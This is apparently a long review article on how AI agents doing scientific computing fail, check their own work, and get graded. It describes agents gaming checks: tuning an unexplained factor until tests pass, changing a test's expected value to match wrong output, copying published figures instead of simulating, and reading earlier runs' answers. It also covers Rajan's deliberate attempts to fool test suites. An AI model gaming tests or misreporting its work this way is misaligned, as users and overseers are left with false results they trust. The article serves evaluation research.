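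The agent computed the right value about equally often in all four conditions, and most of the loss in accuracy came at the last step. Telling the agent to round correctly made almost no difference, but telling it which file to use removed the loss. The team stopped GPT-5.2 just after its first successful simulation on 131 questions, then continued each attempt three times with each kind of delivery. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents, although the simulations were identical.

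A careful reader could have seen from the logs, without rerunning anything, that the agent never opened the report. The experiments were needed to show that this mattered and that careless rounding was not the main problem.

Rerunning the questions also showed that 42 of the 200 were defective. Some lacked units, some had values that changed with the solver's settings, and one had the wrong answer marked as correct. Someone reading only the logs might have blamed the agent for the resulting failures.

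### What a rerun adds and what it costs

The best argument for relying on logs is that a diagnosis can be useful without being certain. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve a spreadsheet agent's written instructions, the agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original method of analysing failures. Reading logs is also cheap, at about 18 cents per log for the less expensive version of AgentRx. In scientific computing, the evidence can also be unusually clear, such as a solver's measured convergence order being lower than the plan specified.

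The argument for reruns is that an error is decisive only in relation to what would have happened without it, which a log doesn't record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore propose as a reporting standard that anyone who claims a run failed because of a particular step should restore the run to a saved state, change that step and continue several times. They would also accept a method that only reads logs if its developers have tested it on cases confirmed by reruns and reported its error rate.

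Runs need to be repeated because agents are inconsistent. GPT-5.1 attempted each of the 200 PHREEQC questions four times with the table of contents, and it answered 118 of them correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Based on the published counts, about a third of its failed attempts would have succeeded on an unchanged rerun. One success after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction fixed the failure, unless unchanged reruns succeed less often.

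The computing time for these reruns adds up quickly. Suppose three steps in the log look suspect. Continuing from each step three times with the correction and three times without it takes 18 runs. If each run includes a ten-hour simulation, the test needs 180 hours of computing. The system must also be able to save and restore its state, and *DoVer* reports that adding this to existing systems took considerable engineering work.

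How much of a run must be repeated depends on which stage is suspected of failing. To test the diagnosis, a system can reuse the saved results and repeat only the judgement, as in the PHREEQC experiment. Testing the code or the choice of method usually means running the simulation again.

A coarser grid would make the reruns faster, but it can hide the cause. The cooling rod simulation with a time step of 0.006 is unstable at h = 0.1, where the limit is 0.005. At h = 0.2 the limit is 0.02, so the same time step is stable and the rerun wouldn't show that it caused the failure. Screening the candidates first is safer. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowFixer, a repair system that checks each proposed repair against rules inferred from the workflow and runs only those that pass. FlowFixer repaired 71.3%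 of the failed workflows in its test.

### When several steps are to blame

Both the benchmarks and the definition of t* assume that correcting one step would have fixed the run. But if a rod solver uses π instead of π² and also misplaces an end of the rod, the run still fails when only one of those errors is corrected. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the right answer. Finding that set can take many more reruns, since a run of 30 steps has 30 single steps but 435 pairs. Their experiments mostly look for a single step, which is also what the benchmark labels identify.

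The opposite problem arises when either of two corrections would have saved the run. Suppose the coding agent flips a sign at step 7 and the reviewing agent approves the result at step 9. The run would have succeeded if the coding agent had got the sign right, or if the reviewing agent had caught the mistake and sent the code back. The definition picks the earlier step, so the failure counts as an implementation error. Statistics on decisive errors will therefore tend to understate failures of diagnosis, because a reviewer can only miss a mistake made at an earlier step.

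Some runs have no clearly wrong step. In one project studied by Fei and colleagues, an agent had to recover the unknown parameters of six PDE problems and was scored on its average over the six. It correctly identified a Darcy flow problem, with a score of −12.1, as the main drag on its average. After one unsuccessful attempt to improve that score, the agent spent its remaining effort on a problem where it was already ahead. This raised that problem's score from 0.38 to 0.79 but the average by only 0.07. A gain of half a point on the Darcy problem would have raised the average more. The agent's work on the other problem was sound, but it divided its effort poorly over many steps.

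## Whether agents notice that their own results are wrong

Failed runs are weak evidence of how well an agent diagnoses its own work, because when the agent catches and repairs a mistake, the run succeeds and isn't counted as a failure. To measure diagnosis, researchers have to give the agent a separate test that includes both results with known errors and results known to be correct (the controls), and score its mistakes on both.

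### Misses and false alarms

An agent can accept a wrong result, which is a miss, or reject a right one, which is a false alarm. Counting only misses would reward an agent that rejected everything. In *Solver to System*, eight open-weight models compared a solver's code with its equation, its output and a description in words, and judged whether all four agreed. They reported a disagreement in 63% of cases with faulty code and in 47% of cases where everything agreed, so the fault raised the rate by only 16 percentage points.

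Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often ten agents' own checks missed wrong solutions and rejected right ones on general command-line tasks. They rebuilt the state in which each agent first had a complete solution, graded it, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's checks. The agents almost always checked their work. On average, their checks exposed 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones. These averages imply that roughly 31 in 100 first solutions were right.

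| Per 100 first solutions | Checks report an error | Checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| 31 right | 3 (false alarms) | 28 |
| 69 wrong | 42 | 27 (misses) |

Therefore, only about half of the solutions that passed were right. With the same checks, if a model's first solution was right 80% of the time, about 90% of its passing solutions would be right. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests coding agents that extend a program in stages, reports a similar result. When the agent's own tests passed, the hidden tests also passed 52.7% of the time. This rate was only 24.5% if the previous stage had failed.

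Planting errors is the easiest way to obtain wrong results to test a system on. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) warns, however, that a system can spot a randomly flipped sign by checking the algebra, without understanding the physics. It recommends errors that are consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside the range where it is valid. A system may also find a real error that nobody planted, which automatic scoring would count as a false alarm.

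Planted errors also don't show whether an agent would notice its own mistakes, since its checks may be based on the same misunderstanding. In the finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading in its code and in the expected values of its tests. On another task, its expected value was correct but its output was wrong, and it changed the expected value to match the output. An agent's own mistakes can also lead it to reject correct work. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), models checked a colleague's correct calculations. In 11 of 16 false alarms, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the value it had obtained when it did the calculation itself.

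### Wrong simulations declared finished

*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested 12 models on scientific software, which they operated through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Fourteen of the tasks used OpenFOAM. In each, the agent had to solve a flow problem on a coarse and a fine mesh and deliver a table of values for each mesh, within 100 steps and three hours. The grader checked the format and restarted its own solver from the delivered values to see whether they changed. It also compared key quantities with reference ranges and looked for shortcuts. Of the 168 runs, 77 passed and 91 failed.

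In 31 of the 91 failures, the agent ended the run itself, with a median of 66 steps unused. In 18 of those 31, it declared the task done without noticing a fault. Twelve of these faults were settings that contradicted the instructions, and six were exports that degraded a correct solution. In a separate count of the 25 failures in which the agent delivered both tables, eight showed evidence of the fault on the screen before the agent stopped, such as values with too few digits or residuals still around 10⁻⁴.

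The agents mostly checked their files by counting rows and looking at the shape of the table. These checks can catch a missing or truncated file, and in two runs they caught a problem that the agent fixed before passing. They can't catch a wrong value, because it doesn't change the number of rows or columns. For example, the rod solver with π in place of π² still returns nine temperatures for nine grid points.

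A useful check measures something that the fault would change. In one run, Kimi K3 printed the pressure at a reference point on both meshes and found that the fine-mesh simulation held the pressure fixed in the wrong cell. It reran that simulation and exported the new result at step 96.

The 18 undetected faults aren't equally serious. Five of the six bad exports lost digits because the agent used a converter that prints six significant figures, while the instructions required at least eight. In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average velocity from its own table and got 17.5451976, but the instructions prescribed 17.5451965. It stopped anyway, with 59 steps left, though few engineers would mind an error of 6 parts in 100 million.

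The wrong settings matter more. They caused 20 failures, including those in which the agent ran out of steps. In 15 of the 20, the solver converged to a different solution. In eight, correcting one word or line in the agent's files was enough to pass.

None of these figures is a miss rate, because the study didn't count the faults that agents caught and repaired. The same is true of its results for Ansys Fluent, another fluid-dynamics package. In seven failed runs, the screen showed a physically implausible number, such as zero drag on a cylinder in a flow, and the agent never found the cause. Kimi K3 made the same mistake with the cylinder and saw the same zero, but it realised that it had not selected the cylinder's wall, and it passed. GPT-5.6 Terra also found the zero implausible but concluded that its settings were correct.

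The study does not score false alarms either, though some agents checked too much. On one Ansys task, GPT-6 Astra finished the set-up by step 54 and spent the other 46 steps re-checking it without starting the solver. Agents could see only their last five steps, so GPT-6 Astra may have lost track of what it had already done.

### A simulator that lacks real physics

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) includes a test with controls. A heater warms one face of a plate of unknown material, and the other face cools to the air. The agent must report how well the plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how readily it loses heat to the air. For each property, it gives a range it is 95% sure contains the true value. It starts with temperature readings from one experiment, can design four more experiments, and can fit a supplied simulator to the readings.

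The "real" plate is itself a simulation, run at four times the resolution, so the researchers know its properties exactly. In some tasks it also includes physics that the supplied simulator leaves out:

- a glued joint inside the plate
- heat radiating from the hot face
- heat escaping through the sides
- a conductivity that changes with temperature

In about 30% of tasks, the controls, nothing is wrong.

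A wrong simulator can still fit the readings well. In one example with a glued joint, the best fit looks nearly perfect, but the conductivity it gives is 12% too low. The remaining differences between the fit and the readings are a clue to the error, because they form a pattern and reach about 25 times the measurement noise.

Each range receives an interval score, which is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, both measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better. The table shows four possible answers when the true conductivity is 0.70.

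| Reported range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | 0.34 | 40 × 0.058 = 2.32 | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | 0.04 | 40 × 0.216 = 8.62 | 8.66 |

Because of the factor of 40, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the range it believes is 95% likely to contain the true value. Moving one end of the range outwards by a small amount adds that amount to the score, but subtracts 40 times as much if the true value lies further out. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so the best range leaves 2.5% at each end. An agent that wrongly trusts the simulator is penalized for missing the true value, and one that wrongly distrusts it is penalized for the extra width.

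Nine models attempted 93 tasks three times each. The next table shows how often their ranges contained the true value on the controls and on the 38 tasks with missing physics. A run without an answer counts as a miss.

| Model | Controls | Missing physics | Missing physics, highest reasoning setting tested | Named the missing effect (default setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
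| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 94% | 100% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 62% | 93% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 56% | 89% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 49% | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 39% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 38% | not tested | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88% | 22% | 21% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 90% | 20% | 17% | 0% |

At default settings, only Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra had a stated reliability close to their actual reliability when physics was missing. Neither model achieved this by giving wide ranges. Astra's ranges were narrower than those of Opus 5.5, and its typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus. None of the nine models was needlessly cautious on the controls, where each had a median interval score of 0.010 or less.

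Astra usually looked for conditions in which the flawed simulator was nearly right. Two of the ranges in the scoring example are answers that the agents actually gave on a task in which conductivity rose with temperature. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments in which the temperature hardly changed and reported 0.68 to 0.72.

On the tasks with missing physics, Opus had evidence that something was wrong, because its final fit typically differed from the readings by 21 times the noise, compared with 1.4 times for Astra. Even when Opus named the missing effect, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time, compared with 82% for Astra when it had not named the effect. A test that graded only the explanation would not detect ranges that exclude the true value.

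Testing the simulator's predictions would not have exposed the errors either. The agents had to predict the temperature in an experiment with stronger and longer heating than they were allowed to use. The Claude 5.5 models gave a range that contained the right answer in every run with missing physics, even when they got the plate's properties wrong.

The test covers only one kind of measurement, and the agents were judging a simulator that someone else had supplied. For about half of the tasks, the instructions told them to consider that the simulator might be inadequate, which a real user might not think to mention. That warning makes the failures at default settings more striking, but the success of Astra and Fable doesn't show that they would notice a mistake in their own code.

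### More steps, more reasoning or an outside judge

Newer models seem to have largely solved the problem of diagnosing numerical errors. When the simulator's only fault was a grid or time step that was too coarse, the ranges from Astra and all the newer Claude models contained the true value every time, compared with 37% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 14 OpenFOAM tasks in *OSWorld-Science*, and Astra passed 13. Models have improved less at diagnosing missing physics, where Sonnet's score rose only from 39% to 56% between versions 4.5 and 5.5 at default settings.

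A higher step limit wouldn't help an agent that stops with 66 steps left. On the tasks with missing physics, Opus 5.5 also used only about two of its four extra experiments, while Astra and Fable almost always used all four.

More reasoning helped some models a great deal. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 reached 97% on the tasks with missing physics. It wrote about 47,000 tokens per run instead of 3,500, and the cost rose from $0.14 to $1.54. But Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per run and reached only 38%. Weston and colleagues also told the Claude 5.5 models that the fitted ranges assumed a correct simulator and should be widened if the simulator was inadequate, but this made no measurable difference.

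An outside judge needs information that the agent lacked or ignored. In 17 of the 25 OpenFOAM failures with both tables, nothing on the screen revealed the fault, so a second model watching the same screen could easily have missed it too. The benchmark's grader had a correct setup of each problem, which a user with a new problem wouldn't have.

Fixed rules can work without a reference solution, as in Yang's Judge, but they mainly catch the faults their designers expected. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) applied eight such rules to factory simulations built by agents. The rules flagged 16 of 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of 207 valid simulations. One rule, that no worker or machine may be busy while its station is stopped, caught 15 cases of the same error with no false alarms. All eight rules caught only one of the other 15 errors.

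After detecting an error, an agent still has to repair it correctly. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested repaired only 49% of the errors that their own checks had exposed.

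## Whether a high reward means the problem was solved

If an agent misses its own mistake but the result scores low, the system will probably try again, and little harm follows. A high score for a wrong result is worse because the system keeps the result. If the system has a memory, the false score also influences its later choices of method. Wrong results have received high scores in several ways, and no single check would have caught them all.

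### A factor tuned to the test

Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, describes supervising a coding agent, Claude Code, while it wrote a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The reference was CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation. Late in the project, seven of the new program's nine output curves passed the comparison. The other two were off by 1% to 2% near a feature that sound waves in the early universe left in the distribution of galaxies.

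The agent multiplied one term of its formula by an adjustable factor, tried values from 0 to 1, and found that 0.27 brought the largest error on all nine curves below 1%. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change.

The constant 0.27 doesn't correspond to anything in the theory. The motion of galaxies blurs the feature more strongly along our line of sight than across it, but the agent's formula used the same blurring in every direction. In the correct formula, the squared blurring scale rises from σ² across the line of sight to (1 + f)²σ² along it, where f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows. For f = 0.7, that is a factor of 2.9. A constant can approximate this effect at the one set of parameters used to tune it, but it should fail where f is different. Nguyen expects wrong predictions for any other cosmology, though the paper doesn't report errors measured at one.

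Nguyen asked what the factor meant in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT, and the agent confirmed that it had no source in either. The correct fix took three lines of code, and all nine curves then passed without a tuned factor.

Nguyen's written rules already banned fudge factors, but the agent treated 0.27 as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen's test plan also covered several sets of cosmological parameters, but a different check exposed the problem. With the factor set to zero, errors on curves that had passed rose above 1%, which Nguyen took as a sign that the factor was compensating for a fault elsewhere. This is weak evidence on its own, since removing a correct term would also raise the error. The question about the factor's meaning seems to have been more decisive.

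The earlier rod example shows why new test cases can miss a tuned factor. At h = 0.1, the correct solver's temperatures are 0.83% too high, so multiplying them by 0.9918 removes the error.

| Test | Relative error without the factor | With the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original heat supply, h = 0.1 | 0.83% | 0 |
| Original heat supply, h = 0.05 | 0.21% | 0.62% |
| Original heat supply, h = 0.025 | 0.05% | 0.77% |
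| Heat supply 4π² sin(2πx), h = 0.1 | 3.4% | 2.5% |

Testing on a finer grid exposes the factor because the error grows as h shrinks, but testing with a new heat supply doesn't, because the factor happens to help there too. Unseen parameters are a good test only if they change what the factor compensates for.

### Figures without a simulation

An agent can also produce the requested output without doing the work. *FermiLink* (Meng, Bocanegra Vargas and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold that runs simulations with existing scientific software. Each of the 132 tasks told the agent to reproduce a figure from a published paper, using a named software package and that paper's parameters. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which newer models have since replaced.

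| Outcome | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New simulation, close match | 30 | 22.7% |
| New simulation, qualitative match | 35 | 26.5% |
| New simulation, substantial deviation | 9 | 6.8% |
| Replotted without a new simulation | 44 | 33.3% |
| No figure | 14 | 10.6% |

The agents made the 44 replotted figures from data that the papers' authors had released, or from values read off the published figures, sometimes from their pixels. Meng and colleagues say replotting released data may be acceptable but extracting pixels amounts to copying. They say the agents did this when the inputs for a simulation were missing, instead of reporting that they could not do the task.

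If only the figure were scored, the copies would have an advantage, since a figure redrawn from the original data should match better than most figures produced by simulation. If all 44 copies matched closely, a grader that compared only pictures would count 74 close matches, 59% of which involved no simulation. Meng and colleagues therefore call for checking how an agent got its result as well as the result itself.

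### Answers left within reach

A third kind of false success comes from information the agent was not supposed to have. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a test built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. An agent enters a simulated world whose laws differ from Earth's, runs experiments with simulated instruments, and submits a theory of how the world works. The test has five worlds, each with about five hidden rules.

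In early runs, agents could see old logs and shared folders, and some tried to read earlier attempts instead of relying on new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because old logs are useful evidence to anyone trying to solve the problem. But a run that draws on an earlier one doesn't show what the agent can discover by itself, and three such runs are not independent results. ARIA now isolates the runs from each other. Rowstron and Chadha don't report how often agents looked or how much their scores rose.

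GRAFT-ATHENA is designed to reuse earlier runs, so a high reward on a new problem reflects both the agents' ability and the contents of the memory. An evaluator could find out how much each contributes by running the same problems with the memory switched off.

### Choosing the best attempt with the answer in hand

Another weakness of ARIA's score is that it counts only the best of each model's three runs per world. If the runs find one, two and four of a world's five rules, the reported score is 80%, although the average run found 47%. A scientist with three conflicting theories and no list of the true rules would not know which one to keep.

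The score also doesn't account for false rules. A model that finds three rules and invents two more gets the same score as one that finds three and stops, so wrong guesses don't lower the score. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and plan to add penalties.

CodePDE relies on the reference solution even more heavily. Li and colleagues use the error against that solution to pick the best of each model's 32 programs. In the refinement step, they use it again to choose the five starting programs for each equation family, guide the revisions, and pick the best of the 12 refined programs that each model writes.

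The winning program is as accurate as the resulting numbers indicate, so they show what the model can write. But a user without the answer can't rank the programs and could end up with a less accurate one. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 17-fold gain in accuracy from taking the best of 32 programs is available only to someone who can tell which program is best.

Li and colleagues mention that their convergence test, which needs no exact solution, could also select solvers. It would probably remove many unstable programs, but not those that converge to a wrong answer.

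In Toscano and colleagues' table comparing GRAFT-ATHENA with earlier methods, each of ATHENA's errors is the lowest reached at any point during training, which they say matches how they report their own results. Finding that point requires the reference solution. A user has to decide when to stop training without seeing the error, and may stop at a worse point. The user could monitor the residual instead, but a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error.

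This rule treats the two ATHENA systems alike, but the other figures in the table come from published papers, which may report the error at the end of training. On Burgers' equation, ATHENA's lowest error was 7.88 × 10⁻⁹ and the best earlier method's was 8.25 × 10⁻⁹. That gap is under 5%, and a different stopping rule could easily reverse it. GRAFT-ATHENA's error of 1.48 × 10⁻⁹ is less than a fifth of either, so the stopping rule probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

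### More attempts, more false passes

A user without a reference solution has to use some weaker check to choose among attempts, and that check has to be better when there are more attempts.

Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of wrong programs. If an agent writes 32 programs, all wrong, and their chances of passing are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.275,

or just over 27%. A system that keeps trying until something passes would then return a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time, even though the check is right about 99% of wrong programs.

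How strongly a pass suggests that a program is right also depends on how hard the problem is. The table assumes that the check passes every right program and 1% of wrong ones.

| Share of programs that are right | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| None | 100% |

A check that works well on textbook problems may therefore be nearly useless on a problem that the agent can hardly ever solve.

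Treating the programs as independent is a simplification, because programs from one model often share a mistake, as they seem to have done on the reaction–diffusion equation. Shared mistakes make it less likely that at least one wrong program passes, but when one does, many others may pass with it, and their agreement can look like confirmation. A search that uses the score as feedback is more dangerous than random sampling. Nguyen's agent, for example, arrived at 0.27 by searching for the value that would satisfy the tests.

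A second check whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's would cut the chance of a false pass among the 32 from 27% to about 3%, even if it passed 10% of wrong programs.

A noisy score can also mislead, even when no program is wrong. In ARIA's second benchmark, an agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best possible material, and each measurement includes random noise. Suppose ten mixtures all have a true quality of 80 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten readings will be about 88 on average, although the mixtures are equally good. ARIA avoids rewarding luck by scoring the final choice with the noise removed. A system that can't remove the noise could at least measure its winner again and report only the new reading.

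### Graders that reject correct work

A grader can also give a correct result a low score. This mistake gets less attention, partly because people rarely check the grader after a low score.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of 56 research tasks that 42 physicists built from their own projects. An agent submits numerical results and a scientific paper. It passes only if the numbers pass fixed tests and a reviewing agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, finds that the work meets every essential criterion. To check whether a pass meant the problem was solved, physicists read the logs and outputs of all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra, three for each task.

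They distinguish two reasons why correct work can fail. In false grading, the reviewing agent makes a mistake. In a false negative, the task itself is at fault, for example because an instruction is unclear or a tolerance is too strict. The one case of false grading they found occurred because text-recognition software dropped the minus sign from a correctly printed energy. In one of the eight false negatives they found, the task asked for a grid so large that a correct calculation ended in a run-time error.

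Correcting the nine outcomes raises the pass rate from 25 of 168 (14.9%) to 34 of 168 (20.2%). The nine runs were a small part of the 143 recorded failures, but they made up 26% of the successful runs. When few runs succeed, even a low rate of wrongly recorded failures hides a large share of the successes.

The physicists did not overturn any of the 25 passes. That is reassuring, but the passes may have had less scrutiny, because the task authors' job in this review was to explain why runs had failed.

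You and colleagues also had a second reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, grade the same work as GPT-5.6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra's runs, the two reviewers passed 25 and 26. Of 166 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 itself, Sol passed 37 and Opus 44. The paper concludes that Opus is more lenient towards its own model family, but Sol may instead be too strict with Claude's work. Only a human review of the disputed runs could settle this.

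Correct numbers don't guarantee a pass in this benchmark. In the main results, 77 of Claude Opus 5.5's 168 runs passed the numerical tests, but only 46 passed overall. On one task about the electronic structure of layered materials, GPT-6 Astra passed every numerical test but relied mostly on a symmetry argument specific to that case, although the task required a general method. Someone who needed only the numbers might still consider the problem solved.

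*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones in general programming tasks. Developers use these tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the rewards it earns. Each task asks for a fix to a bug in real software and rewards any fix that passes the tests. A correct fix is available for comparison, so running the code can show whether a test is right. The audit first appeared in June 2026 and has grown since.

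Rajan asked models to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The tests were the same, so how often wrong work passes depends on the agent as well as the tests. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing submissions from ordinary runs on another benchmark, where models were not told to fool the tests. Model reviewers confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, though the true number may be higher because they counted only clear cases.

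To repair the weak tests, Sonnet 4 then wrote new ones, each meant to reject a particular wrong fix. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed when run on the correct fix, 65 (61.9%) failed, so a reward based on them would have given nothing for correct work. The faults included a wrong import path and a check that reversed what the function was supposed to do.

Another model's judgments of the new tests were unreliable. Its verdict that a test blocked a wrong fix was correct in only 31 of the 61 cases that running the code could settle. In one version of the experiment, the judge classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

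Running the tests works much better as a filter. Rajan later kept only tests that accept the correct fix and reject the wrong one, and obtained such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training dataset. Newer models may write better tests than Sonnet 4 did, but running each test on a correct solution takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it.

### Testing a reward before trusting it

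An evaluator can look for each of these faults in advance, at very different costs.

| Test | Faults it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen parameters | Tuning to the test cases | A reference solution for each new case |
| Limiting cases | Wrong formulas and invented factors | An expert who knows what should happen |
| Planted errors | Loose tolerances and outputs that nobody checks | Many runs of the grader |
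| Known-good solutions | Graders that are too strict | A correct solution to each task |
| Hidden references | Leaks and selection with the answer | Isolated runs and less feedback for the agent |
| Process check | Skipped or copied work | Complete logs and time to read them |

**Unseen parameters.** On a *FrontierPhysics* task about flow through branching channels, all three GPT-6 Astra runs failed hidden cases with different geometries. Testing on unseen cases can also expose copied figures, because a system can't copy a published curve for a parameter value that the paper doesn't cover. But the evaluator then has to run the simulation too, to get a result to grade against.

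**Limiting cases** are inputs for which theory dictates the answer. For example, with no heat supply, the rod must stay at temperature zero. Another *FrontierPhysics* task required a program that measures the scale of the sound-wave feature that caused trouble for Nguyen's agent. In all three runs, the program reported a precise scale even when the data contained no such feature. One test on data without the feature is enough to reveal this error, and it takes almost no computing.

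Nguyen suggests automating a version of this test by setting every tuned coefficient to an extreme value and rerunning the comparisons before accepting each change. A test that only checked for a rise in error would also flag correct terms, so somebody still has to specify the expected result at the limit or ask where each coefficient comes from. Nguyen's agent answered that question correctly as soon as it was asked, so asking an agent the same question about every new parameter would take very little effort. This evidence comes from a single project, though.

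Computing the same quantity in two ways is a useful alternative when no limit is known. In Meng and colleagues' study of light interacting with matter in a cavity, the FermiLink agent found that its first decay rates disagreed with the widths of the spectral lines, which should follow the same trend. It rejected the rates and fitted them again. A plain coding agent given the same task accepted the wrong rates.

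Rajan tested the graders for 40 scientific computing tasks by corrupting the correct outputs in known ways, such as rescaling values, adding noise or shuffling rows. This produced 780 wrong answers without a language model. The graders for 35 tasks rejected every answer that was clearly wrong by more than their stated precision. Of the other five, one accepted a map with every value multiplied by 1.34, and another checked little more than the number of rows and the smallest value in each table.

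In a separate test, an agent spent up to an hour per task trying to pass without a correct solution. It failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with loose graders. An agent like this looks for shortcuts, whereas planted errors also reveal tolerances loose enough to pass an inaccurate solver that isn't trying to cheat. Four of the five loose graders had straightforward fixes, but the one that accepted the rescaled map needs a specialist to decide how large an error is reasonable.

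Errors planted to evaluate a set of tests must be checked to confirm that they are errors. Rajan hid the correct fix from Sonnet 5.5 and asked it for wrong fixes that would pass the tests. Of the 91 fixes that passed, 28 turned out to be the correct fix. Counting those as false passes would have made the tests look worse than they were.

You et al. tested their reviewing agent on known-good solutions by having it grade the task authors' own papers or manuscripts for 33 tasks. The average score was 96.2%, which they consider good agreement. But this average excludes the essential criteria, which applied to the authors' work on 19 of the tasks. On three of those 19, the authors' work failed at least one essential criterion, so an agent that submitted the same paper would have failed the task.

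On one of these three tasks, about shaping laser light to hold atoms, the physicists had also labelled all three GPT-6 Astra runs as false negatives. Grading the author's paper first would have given an early warning that the grader was too strict. This test cannot detect loose graders, because a grader that accepts everything would also accept the authors' papers.

Isolating each run, as ARIA now does, prevents the agent from reading old answers. Hiding the reference would do more harm to a system like CodePDE, which uses the error as feedback. One compromise is to split the test cases, showing the agent its errors on 50 and reporting the error on the other 50. This would reveal tuning to particular cases, but the agent would still be evaluated as if its user had some reference solutions.

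To estimate what a user without a reference solution would get, the evaluator has to let the system use its own checks to decide when to stop training and which program to choose, and measure that program's error only afterwards. Both the chosen program's error and the lowest error among all candidates are worth reporting, because the gap between them shows how much accuracy the system loses by choosing badly.

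Reading the logs is the most direct but slowest way to find skipped work. In *FrontierPhysics*, task authors analysed 168 of the 4,364 runs (about 4%), and a team of physicists checked their conclusions against the logs. The other models' pass rates were not corrected for wrongful failures, so comparing them with the corrected figure of 20.2% would be unfair.

Simple automatic checks could do part of this work. For FermiLink's tasks, a record of whether the named package ran, with which inputs and for how long, would probably have separated most replotted figures from simulated ones, though it would not show whether the simulation was right.

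These tests also need repeating. SWE-bench Pro's developers spent 404 engineering hours repairing or removing 480 of the large coding benchmark's 731 tasks. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong solution. On the 49 programming tasks with their original tests, replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 had more than doubled the share of tasks whose tests accepted a wrong solution, so a reward that was good enough for an older agent may fail with a newer one.
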